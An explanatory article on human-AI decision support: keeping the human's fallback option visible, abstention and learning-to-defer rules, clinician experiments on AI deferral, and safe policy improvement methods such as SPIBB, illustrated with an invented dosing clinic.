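# Keeping the human's own fallback option visible when AI systems give recommendations

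## What is a fallback option, and what does it mean to keep it visible?

AI systems recommend drug doses, driving routes, loan decisions and software changes, and in many of these settings a person still decides whether to follow the recommendation. That person usually has other options that don't depend on the AI, such as leaving things as they are, following the usual rule, using their own judgement, asking a colleague, or stopping. Asking whether the recommendation is better than what they would have done anyway is more useful than asking whether it looks reasonable, but that comparison is easy to skip when the screen shows only the recommendation. Engineers, doctors, lawyers and machine-learning researchers have all worked on parts of this problem, mostly using different vocabularies, so a few terms need defining first.

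### Proposal, fallback and default

A *proposal* is what the AI system recommends or is about to do. The definition covers actions as well as recommendations because some systems are advisers, which only recommend, while others are agents, which also act, for example by sending an email, running code or moving money.

A *fallback* is what the person would do without the proposal and can still do now. This excludes alternatives the person wouldn't have chosen and options that have expired.

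The *default* is the option that takes effect if the person makes no choice. It may be the proposal, the fallback or neither. People often confuse the default with the fallback, but the two can differ, as in satellite navigation.

Suppose a navigation device finds a quicker route while a driver is on a motorway. The new route is the proposal, and the driver's current route is the fallback. The fallback stays the same however the device handles the proposal, but what happens if the driver does nothing can differ. TomTom, which makes navigation devices and apps, offers several settings. With "Always take the fastest route", the app switches by itself, so the proposal is the default. With "Ask me so I can choose", the app asks the driver. On some TomTom devices, the driver has to tap a balloon on the screen to accept the new route and otherwise stays on the original one, according to the company's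 *Alternative routes* help page. In that case, the fallback is the default.

A column on the technology site Android Central, *Is anyone else sick of this unreliable Google Maps tool?*, complains that Google Maps moves drivers onto a "faster" route unless they cancel quickly enough. The columnist also accepted one such suggestion, to avoid a fifteen-minute slowdown on a drive home of a little over an hour. Many other drivers did the same, the side roads jammed, and the trip took two and a half hours. This is one anecdote, and we can't know whether the original route would have been quicker. A motorcyclist commenting under the column says that with both hands on the handlebar and the phone in a pocket, the only way to keep the old route is to pull over and refuse the new one.

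Engineers have long treated the two arrangements as different levels of automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, lists ten levels. At one level, the system acts once the user approves. At the next level up, it acts unless the user vetoes within a limited time. The proposal and the fallback can be identical in both, but if the user does nothing, the system acts only at the higher level. This difference matters because people choose an option more often when it is pre-selected, as Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) found by pooling 58 datasets in *When and why defaults influence decisions*.

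### Kinds of fallback

The simplest fallback is to take no action. *Decision making and consent*, guidance from the UK's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, requires doctors to tell patients the potential benefits and risks of each option, "including the option to take no action". The guidance is right to treat inaction as an option with its own consequences, because an untreated illness continues to develop.

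Another fallback is current practice, the protocol or rule already in use. In rural India, nearly a million community health workers, known as ASHAs, support mothers and newborns under government-approved protocols, and some now have chatbots to consult. A worker who distrusts the chatbot can still follow the protocol. She may also be able to hand the case over to someone more senior, but that is a fallback only if the senior person can respond before the decision is due. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) describes workers with limited training, minimal supervision and often delayed access to expert advice.

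The person's own plan is the hardest kind of fallback to identify, because it may not exist until the person stops to form it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Without that first answer, nobody can tell what the advice changed.

Finally, the person may be able to stop. For AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, the AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. Stopping is only sometimes a useful fallback, because a lift standing at a floor with its doors open is in a safe state but an aircraft at cruising height with its engines off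 is not.

None of these fallbacks is good merely because it is familiar. A *known-safe fallback* is one with evidence of acceptable results in conditions like the present ones. A dosing rule with a long record in adults is known-safe for the next adult, but not for a small child.

Showing people their fallback, an option they already had, is also a more modest job than widening their options. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory research note, contains draft instructions for an AI adviser to help people notice "different options, intermediate paths" and ways to get help or more information. In one of its scenarios, the head of an AI company is torn between pausing development and continuing. In the model answer, the AI suggests a new option, a 90-day pause with stated criteria for resuming.

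### A dosing example

In an invented example, a clinic adjusts each patient's dose of a drug using a years-old rule that works for 80% of patients. The clinic then gets an AI system that proposes its own dose. Three quarters of the patients are *familiar*, meaning they resemble the patients in the data used to build the system, and the AI's dose works for 90% of them. The remaining quarter are unfamiliar, and the AI's dose works for only 60% of them. The old rule works equally well in both groups.

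| What the clinic does | Familiar patients (75%) | Unfamiliar patients (25%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the current rule | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always accepts the AI's dose | 90% | 60% | 82.5% |
| Takes the better option for each patient | 90% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Takes the worse option for each patient | 80% | 60% | 75% |

Each row of the table is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The clinic's existing rule is the *baseline policy*, the one that new policies are measured against. Always accepting the AI's dose beats the baseline by two and a half points, and choosing correctly when to accept it would add another five.

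The old rule can be used in three places. The first is the AI system itself. For an unfamiliar patient, the software could give the rule's dose, give no recommendation (*abstention*), or pass the patient to a particular doctor (*deferral*). When it should do any of these is a separate subject, and the fallback can work without the person in the clinic ever seeing it.

Developers can also compare the AI's proposals with the old rule, before or after the system goes into use. They would check both whether the new policy does better on average and how often it leaves someone worse off, because a policy can improve the average and still harm some people. The *harm rate* is the share of all cases in which following the AI's policy leaves someone worse off than the fallback would have. If the clinic always accepts the AI's dose, at least 20 of every 100 unfamiliar patients lose a treatment that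 would have worked, because the rule works for 80 of them and the AI's dose for 60. Unfamiliar patients are a quarter of all patients, so the clinic's harm rate is at least 5%.

The system can also show the fallback next to the proposal to the person who decides, which is what keeping it visible means. A developer can do any one of these without the others, for example by testing a system carefully against the old rule and then shipping a screen that never shows that rule.

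### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* is accepting a proposal that is worse than the fallback, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is better. In the clinic, a doctor over-relies by giving an unfamiliar patient the AI's dose and under-relies by sticking to the old rule for a familiar patient.

Most of the research defines these errors differently, which affects how to interpret its numbers. The experiments borrow a set-up from older work on human advice. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it, and the AI is now the advisor. Researchers differ on what counts as an error. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which 10 of their 22 studies take, following incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance,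 regardless of what the person would have answered alone. If the doctor's dose and the AI's dose would both have failed, accepting the AI's still counts as over-reliance, even though it left the patient no worse off.

Another 10 studies score only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, counts over-reliance when a person who was right at first switches to the AI's wrong answer. Researchers can't infer anything about reliance when the two agree from the start. This method is close to measuring against the fallback, with the person's first answer as the fallback, but a fallback can also be a clinic's rule or a colleague.

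Scoring by right and wrong also penalizes good decisions that turn out badly. When a familiar patient is given the AI's dose, there is a one in ten chance that it fails. If it does, the score records over-reliance, even though accepting the dose was clearly the better bet. "Worse than the fallback" therefore has to mean worse in expectation, given what one could have known at the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bases its definitions on expected results for reasons like this. It compares real decision-makers with a "rational baseline", the best result from always following the same source, human or AI, and a "rational benchmark", the result of choosing the better source case by case. In the clinic, these are 82.5% and 87.5% if the only thing anyone can tell about a patient in advance is whether they are familiar.

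Most usefully, they split the shortfall into two parts. One comes from accepting the AI's advice too often or too rarely overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from accepting it in the wrong cases. The ideal doctor in the example accepts the AI's dose for 75% of patients. A colleague who also accepted it for 75%, but picked them at random, would have a success rate of 81.9%, which is worse than accepting every dose. Because the colleague's overall reliance is perfect, the whole gap between the two doctors is discrimination loss.

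How common the two errors are depends a lot on the setting. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes over-reliance as the most frequent error in experiments up to then. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a higher rate of under-reliance than over-reliance among teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped, and bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. Those percentages are shares of different pools, so they don't show which error led to more wrong answers. Both rates also varied widely. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs supported a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

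### What a visible fallback looks like

For a familiar patient, the clinic's screen might show this (the doses are invented too):

> Proposed dose: 6 mg a day, which should work in about 90 of 100 patients like this one.
>
> Current rule: 5 mg a day, which should work in about 80 of 100.
>
> Certainty: high, because the system's data include many similar patients.

The fallback here is a specific dose with its own expected result, in the same units as the proposal. A "reject" button would not be enough, because the doctor would have to work out what rejecting leads to. Some navigation devices already come close to showing a fallback this way. On the settings that TomTom's *Route planning* page describes, tapping "Info" shows a summary of both the original and the alternative route, and the driver picks one. This is weaker than having the fallback on the screen from the start, because the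 driver has to tap to see it. The FAA standard recommends giving automated and non-automated cues equal prominence, so that users can look for evidence on either side before they act.

For an unfamiliar patient, an accurate display would have 60 in the first line and "low" in the third. But a system that can print this has no good reason to propose the dose, and could go straight to the current rule. The display is more useful in less clear cases. For example, the software might class a patient as familiar and print 90, while the doctor knows that the patient started another medicine yesterday that isn't in the records yet. The doctor then has a reason for doubt and a definite dose to go back to. If the doctor doesn't know about the other medicine either, the display only makes the wrong dose look better.

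A visible fallback may be easier to compare with the AI's recommendation. In five studies using a maze-solving task, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-relied less on the AI when its explanation was easier to check, and also when a correct answer paid more. But they also describe earlier work in which prompts to think harder made people reject more of the AI's answers, both wrong and right.

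The clinic's numbers show why that second result is a worry. Let *a* be the share of familiar patients for whom the doctor accepts the AI's dose, and *b* the same share for unfamiliar patients. The success rate, in percent, is then

80 + 7.5*a* − 5*b*

A doctor who accepts everything has *a* = *b* = 1 and gets 82.5. If seeing the fallback makes this doctor warier with all patients, so that both shares drop to 0.5, the result falls to 81.25. If *a* drops only to 0.9 while *b* drops to 0.4, the result rises to 84.75. For a doctor who starts out accepting everything, showing the fallback helps only if it makes the doctor more selective, with acceptance falling less than two thirds as much among familiar patients as among unfamiliar ones.

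## When should an AI system hold back its advice, and how do people then decide?

For an unfamiliar patient, the clinic's software could leave the AI's dose off the screen. The doctor would then use the current dosing rule and wouldn't have to notice that the AI's dose was bad. A well-established rule for when a system should withhold its advice assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate. An experiment with 259 clinicians also suggests that people decide less well after the AI abstains than they would with no AI at all, although most tests of such systems assume that they decide equally well.

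### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should refuse to answer. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule in terms of costs. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs a fixed amount *c*, which they take to be below 0.5. Suppose the system's best answer has a probability *p* of being right. Giving that answer costs 1 − *p* on average, and abstaining costs *c*. The system should therefore abstain when

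1 − *p* ≥ *c*, or equivalently *p* ≤ 1 − *c*

If *c* is 0.2, the system should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. The proof in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) is essentially that the total loss is the sum of the losses in individual cases, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case also minimizes the expected total.

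*c* measures the harm of abstaining as a fraction of the harm of an error. If a wrong dose does 20 times as much damage as a needless referral, *c* is 0.05 and the system should answer only when it is more than 95% confident. For a yes-or-no question, the system should never abstain if *c* is above 0.5, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

In the clinic, setting *c*, the penalty for abstaining, to 0.2 gives exactly the right behaviour. The AI's dose appears for familiar patients, for whom it works 90% of the time, but not for unfamiliar ones, for whom it works 60% of the time. The right penalty depends on the fallback, which here is the current rule, and that rule fails 20% of the time.

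### Comparing the AI with the person

A fixed cost is right only if the fallback is equally good in every case. But a doctor may be excellent with heart patients and poor with kidney patients. *Learning to defer*, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed in *Predict Responsibly*, takes the person's abilities into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace the fixed cost with the person's own expected error. If the person has a probability *q* of being right on a case like this one, deferring costs 1 − *q*, and the system should defer when

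*p* ≤ *q*

The system should advise only where it is more likely to be right than the person. This can give the opposite result from Chow's rule. Under Chow's rule with *c* at 0.2, a system that is 60% likely to be right would abstain even if the doctor is only 55% likely to be right, and a system that is 95% likely to be right would answer even if the doctor is 97% likely to be right.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) combines the two rules in one formula. The system defers to the person when the AI's expected loss exceeds the person's by at least *c*, which now covers only the burden of asking, such as the doctor's time. Removing the term for the person's loss gives Chow's rule.

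To use any of this, a developer needs records of people's past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a person who has information the system lacks, like the doctor who knows about a patient's new medicine. The software can't identify which patients have started a new medicine, but it can learn from the records which kinds of cases doctors tend to handle well.

They also show why it can be a mistake to build the AI first and add deferral afterwards. In their example, cases fall into two groups, and the person is always right about the larger one. The software can separate categories only with a straight line. If developers train it on all the cases, the line is a compromise that fits neither group well. If they train it together with the deferral rule, the software can leave the larger group to the person and fit its line to the smaller one. The AI system that is most accurate on its own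 is therefore not always the best one to pair with a given fallback.

In this theory, the AI decides alone whenever it doesn't defer. An adviser's proposals still have to go through a person, who may reject good ones and accept bad ones. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing the person's error rate with and without the advice. The system should show its advice only where doing so lowers the error rate. For example, the AI's dose might work for 90% of a group of patients and the doctor's for 80%. If the doctor accepts the AI's dose only half the time, at random, showing it raises the success rate by five percentage points rather than ten.

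One method for choosing when to show AI advice was tested on records of people sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones. People were right about 79% of the time without AI help and about 76% with AI advice on every email. When the method could show advice on at most 30% of emails, accuracy reached about 81%. A simpler policy, which showed advice on the emails that looked hardest to classify, never did better than showing none. Advice doesn't necessarily help on hard emails, since the AI may also classify them poorly.

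Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 new participants. Some participants got advice when the method chose to show it, while others could request it themselves. On a task with blurred images, the method's choices led to higher accuracy, 80% against 77%. On the emails, accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants in the email study followed 85% of the advice the method chose to show and 96% of the advice they requested. People who ask for advice may be less sure of their own answer, so this doesn't prove that asking makes people more willing to follow it. But it does suggest that showing advice at the right moment isn't enough if people ignore it.

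### What goes wrong when confidence is only an estimate

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are substantially wrong.

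Many errors in the estimates are harmless. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that with *c* at 0.2, the system should answer at a true probability of either 0.88 or 0.96. An error matters only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold, and the loss is then the distance between the true probability and the threshold. If the clinic's software estimates 90% for an unfamiliar patient whose true figure is 60%, the patient gets the AI's dose and loses 20 percentage points.

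According to *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), recalibrating a system, so that 90% of the answers it scores at 90% are right, removes only part of the loss from bad estimates. The rest comes from giving the same score to cases that are really different. Suppose the clinic's software gives every patient a score of 82.5%. The score is perfectly calibrated, because the AI's dose works for 82.5% of all patients. But it is also above the 80% threshold, so the software never abstains, and the clinic misses the five points it could have gained by telling the two groups apart.

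Unfamiliar patients are an especially difficult case for confidence scores. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to abstain: ambiguity, when similar past cases had different outcomes or the model can't capture the pattern, and novelty, when the case is unlike anything in the training data. Many common models learn only how a patient's features relate to the right answer, not which patients are typical or rare, so their scores can detect ambiguity but not novelty. A clinic using one of these models would need a separate check on how closely each new patient resembles those in the training data.

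### What an imperfect detector is worth

With a perfect check, the clinic's success rate is 87.5%, as in the earlier table. A more realistic check might hold back the AI's dose for 80% of unfamiliar patients and, by mistake, for 10% of familiar ones. If doctors accept every dose they see and otherwise follow the current rule, the success rate is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89% for familiar patients and 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76% for unfamiliar ones. Since three quarters of patients are familiar, the overall rate is 85.75%.

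| When the software holds back | Patients with no AI dose | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 82.5% |
| For 27.5% of patients, picked at random | 27.5% | 81.8% |
| For 80% of unfamiliar and 10% of familiar patients | 27.5% | 85.75% |
| For all unfamiliar patients and no others | 25% | 87.5% |

The imperfect check still delivers about two thirds of the possible gain. Holding back advice as often but at random is worse than never holding it back.

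### Learning from treatment records when to abstain

In the cases so far, developers could check the AI's past answers against the right ones. Treatment records are harder to learn from, because each patient received only one treatment and nobody knows how the other would have worked. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, using policies that choose between two treatments for each patient or abstain.

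A policy that abstains is credited with the average result of a coin toss between the two treatments, plus a small bonus, *k*, to make abstention worthwhile. Picking the better treatment beats a coin toss by half the difference between the treatments, so abstaining scores higher when that difference is less than 2*k*. With a bonus of two percentage points, the policy should commit to a treatment only if it beats the other by more than four points.

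The true differences are unknown, so the method looks for disagreement between good policies. It has four steps:

1. Split the records in half and use the first half to find the policy with the best estimated results, the leader.
2. Collect the near-optimal policies, meaning those whose estimated results are so close to the leader's that the data can't reliably separate them.
3. Turn each of these into an abstaining policy, which follows the leader where the two agree and abstains where they disagree.
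4. Use the second half of the records to pick the abstaining policy with the best results, bonus included.

For example, suppose the leading policy gives a drug to everyone over 60, and a policy that starts at 65 does almost as well. Both policies would give the drug to an 80-year-old and not to a 50-year-old, so the combined policy does the same. It abstains for people between 60 and 65, where the two disagree. The method doesn't need a separate estimate of the drug's effect on each kind of patient, which is often hard to get.

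Giving a policy a bonus for abstaining lets it learn faster. *Regret* is how far a learned policy falls short of the best policy that always picks a treatment. Without abstention, the guaranteed limit on regret generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of records. With the bonus, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. A hundred times as many records would cut the first limit to a tenth and the second to about a hundredth. Learning is normally slow because it takes a lot of data to tell two nearly equal treatments apart, but a policy that earns a bonus for abstaining can skip those cases.

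But the speed depends on the bonus. Halving it doubles the limit, and removing it returns the guarantee to the slower rate. The scoring also favours abstention, since only the learned policy can collect bonuses, not the policy it is compared with.

The bonus also relies on the strong assumption that whatever happens after an abstention is better than a coin toss by the same amount in every case. This doesn't hold in the clinic. If the two treatments are the AI's dose and the current rule's dose, a coin toss between them would work for 85% of familiar patients and 70% of unfamiliar ones. If the doctor instead follows the current rule after every abstention, treatment works for 80% of patients in both groups, which is five percentage points worse than the coin toss for familiar patients and ten points better for unfamiliar ones.

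A wrong bonus can harm patients. With a bonus of six points, the policy would abstain for every familiar patient, because the two doses differ by only ten points and the cut-off is twelve. Its calculated score for these patients would be 91%, but in the clinic they would get the current rule, which achieves 80%.

Sawarni and colleagues also justify the bonus for abstaining without assuming that an expert is available. If outcomes may have changed since the records were collected, choosing a treatment by coin toss loses half as much in the worst case as committing to one treatment. In another version of their method, the existing policy decides whenever the system abstains, and a statistical test compares the combined result with that policy alone. This version uses the real fallback instead of an assumed bonus.

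### How clinicians decide after an abstention

Developers usually test these methods by simulation. They collect people's unaided answers and the AI's answers to the same cases, then insert the unaided answer wherever the AI would have abstained. Giacchetta and colleagues also learn their policy from the decisions of people who had no AI help, and they assume that a person's decision depends only on the information shown for that case. But people may decide differently when an AI tool withholds advice on some cases than when they have no tool at all.

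Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a long-term lung disease. A patient can have several of these or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment.

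Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. They then treated six more with an AI tool that scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100. For three of those six patients, at least one score was likely to mislead. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the tool withheld any score likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Before starting, this group had to confirm that a deferral meant the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

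The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so the tool caught every wrong score. About 11% of the withheld scores were correct, which the researchers included for realism. These are the results for the conditions with misleading scores:

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
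| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Misleading AI scores led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding those scores brought unneeded treatments back to about the unaided level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the scores. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, they missed 11 more than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues argue that missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unneeded one, so the partial recovery in accuracy may overstate the benefit of withholding scores.

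The increase in missed treatments is statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% is not, and the margins of error are wide. The significance tests compare each AI group with the unaided cases, not with the other AI group, so the five-point recovery is less certain than it looks. The unaided cases also always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the change, though it wouldn't easily explain why only one kind of error stayed high.

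Suppose the clinic's software detects unfamiliar patients perfectly, but the doctors' success rate with those patients drops in this way, from 80% to 73%. The overall success rate is then 85.75% instead of 87.5%. The imperfect detector lowered the overall rate by the same 1.75 points, so the doctors' reaction could cancel the whole gain from perfecting the detector.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, despite the check at the start. Or the conditions that still had scores may have come to mind more easily, drawing attention away from the one without a score. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the tool deferred.

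Experience with such tools may help clinicians when the tool withholds scores. The share of missed treatments then rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used one at work, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

### An earlier experiment where the message helped

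Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) got a more encouraging result in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred, 20 under each of four message conditions. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI's answer was right for half of them.

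| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, plus its prediction | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues report the first two figures directly, and the last two follow from their averages. Telling people that the AI had deferred improved their accuracy by 3.5 points compared with no message. Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their average accuracy, whether or not they also knew that the AI had deferred.

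The prediction hurt accuracy because people tended to struggle with the same photographs as the AI. Where the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, so its prediction could add little. Where it was wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to sway. When the prediction was the only message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. This is a good argument for a system to withhold an answer it is unsure of instead of showing it with a warning.

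The experiment also shows that a fallback's general record can be misleading. In the data used to set up the system, individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time. On the photographs in the experiment, participants who saw no message were right 58.4% of the time. The comparison is rough, because these were different people and the researchers had selected the photographs. But a system that defers only hard cases will leave people with cases on which they do worse than usual, so the fallback is known to be safe for those cases only if someone has measured it on them.

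### Why the two experiments may differ

Jabbour and colleagues attribute the difference to the AI withholding only some of its answers about a patient. In the Serengeti experiment, each photograph had one question, and people saw either the AI's answer or no answer. The clinicians had three questions per patient and often saw scores for some but not others. They could easily read a blank next to two visible scores as "probably not". This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment can confirm it because neither varied the number of questions.

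The comparisons also differed. The clinicians judged their unaided cases before they had heard of the tool. Bondi's participants had already practised with the AI and seen its predictions before judging any photographs, and the "no message" photographs were mixed in with the others. The experiment shows that a deferral message is better than no message when people already know about the AI, but not that participants did better than they would have without any AI.

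Extra effort may also help more in one task than in the other. Bondi and colleagues think that people who saw the deferral message concluded that the photograph was difficult and looked harder, though they didn't measure how long people looked. Looking harder helps people find a distant gazelle, but it is less clear that it helps them decide whether a patient with ambiguous test results has heart failure. Because the Serengeti results combine missed animals with false sightings, a shift from one error to the other could have gone unnoticed. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would carry over to other data, uses or levels of expertise.

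A system that holds back can also change people's decisions without showing them any message, because it changes which cases reach them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where one condition made up about 3% of the training examples. When set to defer about a tenth of all cases, the methods passed people between 38% and 48% of the cases with the rare condition. This is reasonable, because the software had few examples of the condition to learn from, but it gives the person an unusual mix of cases.

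Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. The same thing happened in reverse with non-smooth galaxies. This is probably because people expect a mix, so after a long run of "smooth" answers they begin to doubt themselves and switch. The researchers suggest telling people that the cases an AI defers to them may be unevenly distributed. A doctor who knows that the software mostly hands over one type of patient has less reason to be suspicious when ten of them arrive in a row.

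### Naming the fallback in the message

"The model defers to you" tells a clinician who should decide, but gives no starting point for the decision. In the dosing clinic, a more useful message might be:

> The AI system has no dose recommendation for this patient because its data include few similar patients. The current rule is 5 mg a day, which should work in about 80 of 100 patients.

A doctor is unlikely to read this as a sign that the patient needs no drug, because the screen shows both a dose and the reason for the abstention. For the patients with respiratory failure, a similar message could state that heart failure remains possible and that the clinician should check for it as usual. That would address both explanations that Jabbour and colleagues propose, by ruling out the reading "probably not" and by keeping heart failure in view next to the conditions with scores.

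However, the clinicians still missed more treatments even though they had already confirmed in writing that a deferral was not a diagnosis. A reminder with each patient might work better than a single check at the start, but that is a guess. A named fallback could also have too much influence. If the current rule is wrong for a patient, printing its dose may discourage the doctor from thinking further, just as a wrong AI dose would. Where the fallback is the doctor's own judgement, as it was for most decisions in these experiments, the message can name the question to consider but not the answer.

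Neither experiment tried a message like this. A good test would randomly assign clinicians to four groups: no AI, silent abstention, "the model defers to you", and a message that names the fallback. The group without AI would need to work at the same time as the others, not before them. Researchers would also have to count missed and unneeded treatments separately, because accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem in Jabbour's study.

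## How can an AI's proposals be held to doing no worse than current practice?

A developer can build the fallback into the AI system's policy instead of withholding bad proposals. The system then departs from current practice only where past records support a change. Several methods do this with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantees often require far more records than anyone has, and most cover only average results, not results for each individual.

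### Learning from past records

*Reinforcement learning* trains software to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. At each step the software observes a *state*, such as a patient's condition, takes an action, such as raising a dose, and receives a reward, such as a point if the patient is well. The action also affects which state comes next. Software usually learns by trial and error, but a clinic can't let it try out doses on patients. *Offline* reinforcement learning instead learns only from records of decisions made by people or older systems.

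The danger is a policy that looks good in the records and does badly in use. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that a bad update can stay in force for a long time, for example when a treatment takes years to show results. *Safe policy improvement* tries to prevent this. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, define the aim as follows. With a probability of more than 1 − *δ*,

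value of the new policy ≥ value of the baseline policy − *ζ*

A policy's value is its expected total reward, *δ* is the accepted chance of failure, and *ζ* is the tolerated shortfall. A clinic that sets *δ* to 0.05 and *ζ* to one percentage point accepts a 5% chance that the new policy is more than a point worse than current practice. Calling the new policy "at least as good as the baseline" therefore means only that it is probably not much worse.

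### SPIBB, step by step

Laroche and colleagues proposed one of the most common methods, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). "Bootstrapping" here means relying on the baseline policy where data are scarce.

Imagine a second clinic, which has no fixed dosing rule. For patients in a certain condition, its doctors hold the dose steady 70% of the time, raise it 20% of the time and lower it 10% of the time. These percentages are the baseline policy for that state. A developer who doesn't know them can estimate them from the records, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The clinic has 200 records of such patients:

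| Action | Records | Patients who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the dose | 140 | 80% |
| Raise the dose | 40 | 85% |
| Lower the dose | 20 | 90% |

Software that simply trusted the records would lower everyone's dose, on the strength of 20 patients. SPIBB instead works like this:

1. Count the records for each action in each state.
2. Mark every action with fewer records than a chosen threshold as uncertain. If the threshold is 30, lowering the dose is uncertain.
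3. Give each uncertain action the same probability as in the baseline policy. Lowering stays at 10%.
4. Give all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the best estimated results. Raising the dose gets the other 90%, and holding it gets nothing.
5. Re-estimate the long-term value of each action, since a change in one state affects the value of actions that lead to it, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

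Because the new policy copies the 10% from the old one, the method doesn't require an estimate of how well lowering works. Whatever its true success rate, lowering contributes equally to both policies, so it cancels out of the comparison. The gain comes entirely from the 70% of patients who switch from holding to raising. If the estimates for those two actions are right, the gain is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 percentage points.

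The price is that the method can neither exploit a good uncertain action nor drop a bad one:

| True success rate of lowering | Current practice | SPIBB | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 85.5% | 90% |
| 50% | 78% | 81.5% | 85% |

Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser variant, which can reduce the share of an uncertain action but never increase it. If the few records on lowering looked bad, this variant could drop it. It has no guarantee, but it was safer than the original in most of their experiments. They suggest this is because the actions that a decent baseline takes frequently tend to be better than average, so cutting the rare ones usually helps.

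In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) object to the all-or-nothing threshold, which freezes an action with 29 records but lets one with 30 take over completely. They instead give each state a budget for change. Shifting probability to or from an action uses more of the budget when the action's estimate is less certain, so the share of patients whose dose is lowered could rise a little above 10% but not to 100%. In their experiments, this method did better than SPIBB both on average and in safety.

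### How much the guarantee is worth

Raising the dose passed the threshold with 40 records, but a five-point lead based on 40 patients could easily be luck. If raising really works for only 75% of patients, the new policy is 3.5 points worse than current practice. A threshold of 30 is therefore much too low to guarantee anything useful. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the shortfall is no more than

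*ζ* = (4*V* / (1 − *γ*)) × √((2/*N*) × ln(2*SA* × 2^*S* / *δ*)) − *G*

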